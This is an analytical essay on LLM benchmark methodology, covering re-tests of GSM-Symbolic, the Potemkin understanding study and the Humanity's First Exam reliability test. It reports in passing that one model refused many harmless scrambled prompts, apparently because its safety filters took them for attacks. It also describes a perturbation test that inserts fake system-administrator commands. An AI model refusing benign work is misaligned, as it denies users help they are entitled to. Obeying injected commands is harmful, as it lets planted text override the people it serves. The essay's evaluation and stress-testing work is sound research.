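To measure how uncertain the shift was, the researchers drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and fitted the statistical model to that sample. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They kept all of a template's answers together, so the procedure didn't treat its variants as independent. They counted a shift as significant if it went in the same direction in more than 97.5% of the usable fits.

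Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, but the drop was statistically significant for only eight. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if nothing had changed. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

A drop that isn't significant may still be real. Llama 3 8B fell by 7.6 points and its instruction-tuned version by 7.1, but only the first drop was significant (p = 0.026 versus 0.078). With 100 original questions, a test can easily miss a drop of this size. The re-test shows that the evidence about most individual models is weak, but it doesn't establish how many of them really do worse with new numbers.

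### Larger numbers

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means that at the cut-off where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below the cut-off was 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to the originals, but widened the ranges to get enough variants. They reported that the range had not increased significantly.

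The toy problem's original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside the template's allowed ranges, as Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article on ICLR Blogposts. They tested two models on plain addition and used the results to estimate how often each would get all the arithmetic in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters the size of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, although one template may not be typical. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

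Długosz and colleagues checked all the problems by adding a measure of number size to the mixed model. They summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, which gives 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the variant in the table. With this measure included, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Larger numbers at most partly explain these four cases. The mixed model measures each drop as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and 0.5 would take a model from 50% on the originals to 33% on the variants. Allowing for number size moved Phi-3.5-mini's ratio from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half of the effect on the logarithmic scale. The smallest Gemma model's ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, and its result stopped being significant mostly because it had been close to the threshold.

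Arithmetic errors also do not seem to fully explain the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the calculations from the tuned Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over four calculations, that gap would grow to about 2.3 points, but the model lost 7.9 points.

Arithmetic and reasoning errors can be hard to separate, even in a single answer. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 made an arithmetic error when it added the 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings from the table and got 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning error by subtracting the total of 238 from its sum, rather than the sum from the total. This gave −80, and the model answered that the problem contained an error.

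### Four other prompts

The researchers then tried four new prompts on the eight models whose scores had dropped significantly. One reworded the solved examples, and another set them out under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop under any of the four prompts.

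Phi-2 was one of the exceptions. It still lost 8.0 and 17.0 points with the two prompts in ordinary language. It gained 3.6 points with one code prompt and lost 2.2 with the other, but neither change was significant. These results suggest that Phi-2 could work out the steps with new numbers but lost points by making mistakes in carrying them out.

We learn less from the change of prompt for the five models. They were chosen because their drops were large, which favours models that had bad luck the first time, so some of the drops would probably have shrunk in any second test. One prompt also caused a bigger problem than the one under study. When Llama 3 8B had to use the three headings, it often gave no answer at all and solved only 16% of the originals, compared with 55% before. Długosz and colleagues think the five may rely partly on familiar patterns, but they could not rule out extreme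 sensitivity to format.

### The reply on significance testing

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism from Ivanova and colleagues, who had used the published scores to test each of the 25 models separately. In those tests, three models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

Two of those four results probably come from a mistake in the published table. It gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B exactly the same average and spread on the variants, and does the same for four other pairs, including Llama 3 8B. Someone seems to have entered one version's results twice. In the table, the base Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6% and the base Llama 3 8B rose from 61.0% to 74.6%. In the re-test, Gemma 7B barely changed (48.0% to 47.7%) and Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

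In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100 and tested whether the 50 scores differed from the score on the originals. The difference was significant for nearly all the models they looked at. But they treated the score on the originals as exact, although it comes from 100 problems answered once. They accepted that their results would not be significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues had made, and said that extensive testing would add little to the paper's main point.

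They objected mainly to the assumption that a model has some fixed chance of getting each answer right. They argued that someone should solve either every variant of a problem or none, depending on whether they truly understand it. Their ideal reasoner is therefore like model A from the first section, which always solves the same items. Gemma 2 9B did not behave like this even when they changed only the names.

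This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, and a significance test on averages doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't show that the average is lower on the variants, and the suggestion that problems had leaked depended on that. Model B, which fails at random, would also fall short of the ideal, but its average would be the same on both sets.

### Whether a shared drop is evidence

Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which looks like more than chance even if most of the individual drops are uncertain. If the models were independent and each equally likely to rise or fall, 19 or more would fall about once in 50,000 tries. But they are not independent, because many are base and tuned versions of the same model or different sizes from the same company. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this by taking one model from each of seven families and testing the seven together. The drop was just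 significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and just missed significance with the smallest (p = 0.078).

Even if the models are unrelated, they all answered the same questions. If the variants have larger numbers, every model that is worse at arithmetic with larger numbers will score lower on them. Averaging across models doesn't remove this systematic error, and testing more models only makes the biased result look more certain. The shared drop is fairly good evidence that these models find the variants harder than the originals, but it doesn't show whether this is because the numbers are larger or because the models had seen the originals in training.

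Mirzadeh and colleagues found that when they changed only the names, scores stayed much closer to those on the original problems than when they changed the numbers. One would expect this if larger numbers caused the drop, but also if the model remembered the solutions, because changing the names leaves the answers the same. A better test would draw new numbers from ranges centred on the original ones. Any drop that remained would be stronger evidence that the problems had leaked.

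### The irrelevant clause

Długosz and colleagues left out the version with the irrelevant clause, so they did not re-test the largest drops in the original study. Those drops are too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on that version than on the original questions.

The added clauses may not always have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions, so the testers had Opus write new clauses, which gave 945 usable problems. The models' scores fell by about as much as in the original study. The testers then asked GPT-5.5 to pick out the clauses that could not reasonably affect the answer. It picked only 117, and on those the scores fell by 0 to 2 points,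 which is indistinguishable from zero.

In one rejected clause, a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, so a careful reader might well change the score. An accepted clause described a discount on orders of 50 or more, but the buyer was ordering fewer.

But the filter may have made the test too easy. A language model chose which clauses were clearly irrelevant, so it may have kept those that language models find easy to ignore. Opus, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the drops were still close to zero. Some failures in the original study are also hard to explain as reasonable readings. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, which were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated his bill using last year's prices. Ambiguous clauses probably explain much of the drop in newer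 models, but without Apple's questions nobody can say how much they explain in older ones.

### Newer models and graded changes

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by changing only how the text looks. They rearranged problems from the AIME competition in 13 ways, for instance by reversing the order of the words, mixing in the words of a second problem, or writing the letters in a zigzag on a grid. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost far more. For example, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%.

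These losses can reflect trouble with reading as well as mathematics, because a model has to decode the text before it can solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when it wound up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the lower score reflects trouble with reading. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attack.

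The same researchers also put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last answer. The open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. For these models, even unrelated questions are therefore not independent test items when they share a prompt.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) reuses the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Golsefid kept the original numbers and changed the problems in seven ways, each at five levels. Language models wrote the changed versions and helped to check them, and 4,473 versions passed. For each kind of change, the study reports a collapse point, the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. The table gives the collapse points for the six kinds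 of change that leave the answer the same.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
| Spelling errors and other noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Layout | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Extra background text | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

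A model's overall ability does not predict its result in every row. GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of the unchanged problems and Phi-4-mini only 72%, but with irrelevant sentences added, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest level and Phi-4-mini did not collapse at any level. The two stronger models handled these sentences well, which agrees with the new test of irrelevant clauses. The last row is harder to interpret because, at the higher levels, the added text imitates a command from a system administrator. A model that follows it may be obeying the wrong instruction rather than failing at arithmetic.

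The seventh kind of change made the problems impossible to answer, so the model had to point this out. When essential information was missing, the four models pointed it out in 92% to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed it out in only 7% to 8% of cases, and usually did the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4-mini, the weakest on ordinary problems, did so in 47%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, graded these answers, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

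Golsefid placed the impossible premises at level 5, which distorts that level's average. Across all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the unchanged problems to 65% at level 5. Its accuracy collapsed only on conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions, so the lower average does not reflect a general decline under heavy disturbance.

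## The Potemkin study, defining a concept and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests the same concept with different tasks, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the problems within the same task. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to finish the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't.

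The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. If potemkins are common, an exam that tests understanding in people may lack construct validity for models.

### Why a few questions can be enough for people

Teachers can't test a student's grasp of haikus on every possible poem, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues explain what justifies this inference. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations people can have, and every member except f* is a misunderstanding. The researchers think this set is small because people's mistakes are structured. For example, someone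 who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

A keystone is a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding. In symbols, if f belongs to F_h and agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f*. Suppose people could misunderstand haikus in only two ways, shown in the second and third rows of this table. The columns are three poems, described by the number of syllables in each line, and the entries show whether the poem counts as a haiku under each interpretation.

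| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 7-5-5 | 5-8-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| A person who expects 5-8-5 | no | no | yes |
| A person who accepts any three lines with 17 syllables | yes | yes | no |
| A model that allows seven or eight syllables in the middle | yes | no | yes |

The first two poems form a keystone because a person who judges both correctly can't have either misunderstanding and will also judge the third correctly. The model also judges the first two correctly but gets the third wrong, so the third poem is a potemkin for this model.

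Keystones are therefore a valid test of models if the set of interpretations open to models, F_l, is the same as F_h. They are also valid under a weaker condition, that no interpretation open to a model passes the keystone and goes wrong elsewhere. The example also shows that a single person's misreading is enough to disqualify a keystone. A person could easily believe that the middle line may have seven or eight syllables, and if anyone does, the first two poems are not a keystone. Calling a set of questions a keystone is a factual claim about people that someone has to check.

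Treating a model's understanding as a single function is also a simplification. A function always gives the same text the same verdict, but a model may accept a poem on one run and reject it on the next. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) rejects the idea that a system's understanding must be in one place and show reliably in every ability it supports. It uses the analogy of a jury, whose verdict need not express any single understanding of the case. The definition of a potemkin is also strict, because a single wrong verdict makes f differ from f*. A person who understands haikus but miscounts a syllable would fail by that standard, although most people would call this a lapse in performance.

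### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

The researchers used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways.

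- **Classifying.** The model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists.
- **Generating.** The model had to write an instance that met extra conditions. A literary example might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
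- **Editing.** The model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. It might have to fill a gap in a haiku or alter the payoffs in a game.

The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (One table in the conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

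The first figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing gives a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 means about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, without the doubling.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
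|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, suggests that the researchers doubled the error rate to make the numbers bigger. A better reason is to account for guessing. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, it will guess half of the rest correctly, so doubling its error rate gives the share of questions it didn't know. But this assumes that wrong answers are failed guesses. A model with a definite misconception would be wrong every time the misconception applied, so doubling would exaggerate the problem. Since the study is about misconceptions, the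 plain error rate seems safer. The post overcorrects by also halving the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

### What the averages combine

Averaged over the seven models, 71% of the generated examples were wrong in game theory, 40% in literature and 16% in psychology. Each model produced only one example per concept, so a single model's rate in game theory is based on at most nine answers. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounts for 630 of the 791 answers.

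Some of the failures in game theory may have little to do with understanding the concept. Gemini 2.0 misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples but failed every time it had to generate one. A prompt to generate an example could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where no player can do better without another doing worse) and no repeated numbers. Besides knowledge of the concept, this takes careful arithmetic and search, which are task demands in Millière and Rathkopf's sense. One of the conditions is impossible to meet as printed. It requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, but in a symmetric game two players who choose the same action receive the same payoff.

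The psychology results have a different problem, because some of the errors are probably disagreements about the posts, not misunderstandings of the concepts. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the classifications. In one post the models had to classify, a man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. Reasonable people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the seven models at classifying games, with 9% wrong, but tied for last on biases, with 41% wrong.

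### Models that grade their own answers

Wrong answers could come from a consistent misunderstanding or from conflicting ideas of the same concept. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The models' answers contradicted the original instruction in 11% of cases (0.22 after doubling). The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.5% for its o3-mini.

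This is good evidence of incoherence in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but weaker evidence of it in the other models. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in 2% of cases, although it misclassified 23.5% of the examples in the main experiment. Either most of its errors were consistent, or its own examples were easier to judge than the researchers'.

The second procedure needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. In a separate query, the same model grades each answer. Because a model might approve everything, it also writes a slightly wrong version of each answer and grades that too. Each time the model marks an original answer wrong or an altered one right, it counts as a potemkin.

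In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified second cousins and then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then rejected that answer when grading it. The researchers reason that a rejection always means the model misunderstood something, either when answering or when grading. Wrong answers that the grader accepts go unnoticed, so the researchers report 0.62 as a lower bound on the true rate.

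That figure is doubled as well, and the models gave unexpected grades in about 31% of cases. The argument for a lower bound applies at most to the 31%, and even then it only bounds the share of cases with at least one mistake. Since one mistake in either answering or grading is enough for a disagreement, the error rate per step could be about half as high. Some mistakes may also have nothing to do with the concept. If a model fails to make the "slightly wrong" version wrong and then correctly approves it, the case still counts as a potemkin. The instructions also tell the grader to reject an answer unless all its reasoning is completely correct, so a strict grader could reject sound answers.

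The two self-grading tests rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself on 4.5% of its examples but gave unexpected grades in 43% of cases, while GPT-4o's figures were 32% and 23%. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but two good measures of the same incoherence should be positively correlated.

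### Whether people would pass

The critical post mainly objects that students also memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post adds that the researchers offer no way to prove that any set of questions is a keystone.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they ran a simulation that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten further questions right. When only the definition was required, the models that did better than chance understood 19% of the concepts. When four correct classifications were also required, they understood 40%, which the researchers call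 a modest gain.

But ten right answers in a row is a demanding standard, like pass^k with k = 10. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, a model with 85% accuracy would meet it 20% of the time, and one with 91% accuracy 39% of the time. The simulation supports the claim that a few right answers don't guarantee near-perfect use of a concept, but it doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstands 60% of the concepts from one that understands them all and answers one question in eleven wrong.

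Only a test on people could settle whether definitions are a keystone, and the study has no human control group. Economics students and psychologists took part, but only to write or label examples. To show that the tasks are not too hard for people, the researchers present selected mistakes that they think people typically wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o states that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then fails to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. This example is convincing, since any length between 5 and 9 would work. But hand-picked examples don't show how many of the other failures are equally strange.

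The missing comparison with people matters because the models defined almost everything correctly. Leaving out the few concepts they got wrong can hardly change the results, so the main finding is that these models found definitions easy and the other tasks harder. That would be unremarkable if it were also true of people, but it would be evidence of jaggedness if people who could define the concepts made far fewer mistakes in using them. I would expect a gap between people and models for rhymes and triangles, and a much smaller one for Reddit posts and games with awkward conditions.

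### What a benchmark score still predicts

Mancoridis and colleagues concede that, despite potemkins, benchmarks can still predict how a model will score on similar questions. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, we should expect it to get about 95% right on another sample from the same source, whether it understands the subject or has some strange interpretation that happens to suit exam questions.

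The dispute is about how well success on one kind of task predicts success on another. A teacher who wants a model to correct pupils' haikus can't rely on its score for defining poetic forms, and has to test it on correcting haikus. The researchers conclude that high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their results support the narrower conclusion that these models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. How well one task predicts another can differ from case to case, and methods such as ADeLe, which rates each question by what is needed to answer it, are designed to predict this.

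### Related tests on other models

The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer ones. The closest later work tests similar gaps with different tasks.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three small open-weight models on stories about what people know and do. One of their benchmarks, SimpleToM, asks three two-option questions about each story: what a character knows, what the character will do next, and whether the behaviour was reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.4% of the first kind right, 28.9% of the second and 26.2% of the third. Its average of 51.5% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but none of the three scores is. The two low scores are well below 50%, so the model was favouring the wrong answer on those questions.

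Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. So part of the gap came from the model failing to use information it could supply when asked, which is closer to a performance failure than to a missing competence. Showing it an answered question about the same story raised its prediction accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also varies by benchmark, and on one, Qwen2.5 7B was better at applying mental states than at recognising them.

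*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested stronger models on invented laws of physics, which they can't have memorised along with standard applications. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out an unfamiliar world's rules from descriptions of what happens in it, restate them in a usable form and make numerical predictions from them. A run passed only if every required step was right. Six of 15 runs passed in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and none passed in a more complicated one called Decay World. In Decay World, the models almost never predicted the wrong direction of change, but they often got the size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. Testing only whether they could predict a rise or fall would have missed nearly all of these errors.

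## Humanity's First Exam, easy questions in four versions

The potemkin study had no human control group, and its models are now well over a year old. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, includes answers from human raters and results for 18 models, among them the leading ones of late 2026. Each model answered every question several times and in four versions.

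*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do (its "ceiling") and hide how often it fails at simple ones (its "floor"). In one prompt, the model sees a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. In another, it sees some coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The answer is four.

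### How DeepMind chose the questions

The researchers began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. They added prompts from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500. Many of these prompts required several skills, so a wrong answer didn't show which skill was missing. The researchers sorted the pilot set into 23 narrow skills, such as identifying colours, doing simple arithmetic and obeying a formatting rule, and then wrote new "seed" prompts that each needed only one skill.

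A seed had to pass three yes-or-no checks. Both the task and the mistake had to be easy to explain (simple). People had to be able to solve it with common sense or their eyes, without special knowledge (relatable). And a leading model's failure had to look absurd given its other abilities ("shock value").

In May and June 2026, the researchers also tested each seed four times on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, which left 321 seeds.

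The final test has 136 families covering 20 of the skills. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations, for a total of 544 prompts. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Images appear in 79 families, and the other 57 use only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

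### Sixteen right answers in a row

The main score is family pass^4. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. Family pass@4 is more lenient and measures the share of families that a model solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 80.5%. Faisal reports family pass^4 scores of 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

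Family pass@4 is easy to score well on. A model that gets each answer right 80% of the time would score 99.4% even if the measure required at least one right answer in four attempts at each of the four prompts. Some answers are also easy to guess. A model that can narrow the number of mugs without steam to three, four or five, and picks one of these at random each time, has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues treat family pass@4 as the upper limit of what models can do, but on counting questions part of the score could be due to luck.

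### Whether the errors are random

The average of 85.8% is higher than independent errors would produce in a model that is right 97% of the time. Models need 16 right answers, and such a model would get all 16 in only 0.97^16, or 61.4%, of cases. If models tried each version once, they would need only four right answers, and the figure would be 0.97^4, or 88.5%. The table gives both figures for the range of the top five models.

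| Accuracy on one attempt | Expected share with 4 of 4 right | Expected share with 16 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72.4% |

The top models passed many more families than they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, and they answer the rest correctly almost every time.

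According to Faisal, the researchers sampled each prompt six times, which makes 24 answers per family and 3,264 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of them right, so about 72 were wrong. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six, and the usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of these choices that contain no error. DeepMind seems to have used an estimate of this kind, because 92.4% of 136 families is 125.7, whereas a simple count of passes would be a whole number.

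One wrong answer spoils 10 of the 15 choices, so any family with an error loses between two-thirds and all of its credit. Astra lost 7.6% of the total credit, equal to the full credit for 10.3 families. Its 72 errors must therefore lie in 11 to 15 families, an average of about five or six per family. It got all 24 answers right in each of the other 121 or more families.

Astra is therefore much more like model A from the first section, which always fails the same items, than like model B, which fails at random. A list of the families it fails would still be useful next week. Within those families it is right about three-quarters of the time. It may always fail one of the four versions, or it may occasionally fail each of them. Rewording the question would help in the first case, and asking several times and taking the majority answer would help in the second. The family score is close to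 zero in both cases, but scores for single prompts distinguish them, because a version that the model always fails has a pass@4 of zero.

Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. This is true if the steps are different. If they are all of one kind, the concentration of errors matters more. Astra would rarely fail a chain of steps from a family it has mastered, but would nearly always fail one from a family it struggles with.

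### Errors in seeing

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or a path through an image make up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Since 58% of the prompts contain an image, these prompts would account for more than half of the errors even if images were no harder than text. The figures imply that a prompt with an image produced about twice as many errors as a prompt without one, which is a large difference but smaller than the 73% alone suggests.

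The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model goes wrong when it first processes the image. With more reasoning, a model that miscounts the letters in a word can spell the word out and count again, but it can't correct a misread colour this way because it is reasoning from a wrong description. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, too little computation seems to explain some of the text failures but few of the image failures.

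A few errors may come from ambiguous questions. In the picture of the mugs, for example, the model has to decide which ones count as being at the front. If it decides differently on different attempts, it will be marked inconsistent even though it counts correctly each time.

### What the human raters add

The researchers kept only seeds that at least three of four human raters got right and at least one of the top five models got wrong, which should have favoured people. Even so, the five models did better on a single attempt, scoring 96% to 98%, while Faisal gives the raters' average accuracy as 90.8%. The comparison is rough, partly because the rule about raters applied to the seeds and the models' figure covers all four versions.

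The raters' 90.8% is for single answers, while the models' 85.8% on family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers in a row, so the two figures aren't comparable. If people erred at random, they would pass only 21% of the families (0.908^16). Their errors probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher, but measuring it would require people to answer the same families repeatedly. The results so far show that the leading models fail some questions that most people get right, but not that people are more consistent.

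### How precise the scores are

Like the 50 variants of a GSM-Symbolic problem, the 16 answers in a family are not independent, so the precision of family pass^4 depends on the number of families. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 95% interval from 88% to 97%. For Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5%, the interval runs from about 74% to 87%. These simple estimates are slightly too wide because families can earn partial credit. DeepMind calculated its own intervals from 10,000 random samples of families, keeping each family's answers together, as Długosz and colleagues did with their templates.

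Astra's 11.9-point lead over Carbon is too large to be due to chance. Carbon's 6.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could be due to chance, though a family-by-family comparison might show otherwise.

Scores for single skills are much less certain, because the test has too few families to measure each skill reliably. It was designed so that each failure would point to one skill, but it has only two families on cause and effect, three on arithmetic and four on common sense and everyday physics. A model that fails one of the three arithmetic families scores 67% on arithmetic, which is almost no evidence about its arithmetic in general. Even the 13 families on obeying constraints give only a rough estimate. Individual failures are still informative, since anyone can read the published prompt and see what went wrong.

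### Questions chosen because models failed them

Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes from Astra's score that the best model still fails on roughly one in thirteen easy questions when it has to answer repeatedly. That would be true only if the families were a fair sample of easy questions, but every seed was a question that had already caused at least one error in 20 attempts by the five models.

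A made-up example shows how much such a filter can raise the error rate. Suppose that all five models have an error rate of 1% on 90% of easy questions and 10% on the rest. The average error rate is 1.9%. The chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 18% for a question of the first kind and 88% for one of the second. Among the questions that pass the filter, the harder kind therefore makes up 35% instead of 10%, and the average error rate is 4.1%, more than double the original. The filter would also remove every question that no model ever gets wrong, and these may be the majority in everyday use.

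The check for shock value adds to the problem by favouring mistakes that look absurd, so the test can't measure what share of a model's mistakes are absurd.

The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the seeds test more of Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses than of OpenAI's. This would help OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came first and second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The effect could be small, but a panel with equal numbers from each company would have avoided this possible bias.

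Humanity's Last Exam used a much harsher filter. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model answered correctly. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this explains why its first scores were so much lower than those on popular tests, where chatbots scored above 90%. The low scores partly reflected how the organisers had picked the questions. DeepMind's filter required only one error in 20 attempts, so a model could still get most of the selected questions right most of the time.

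The choice of questions will matter again when DeepMind updates the test. Kaggle, Google's site for data science contests, is running a competition with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Entries are open until 15 December, and Rojas expects the winning ones to influence future versions. If each version adds questions that the latest models fail, scores could stay at the same level for years while the models improve. To measure progress, someone would have to keep testing models on the old questions as well.

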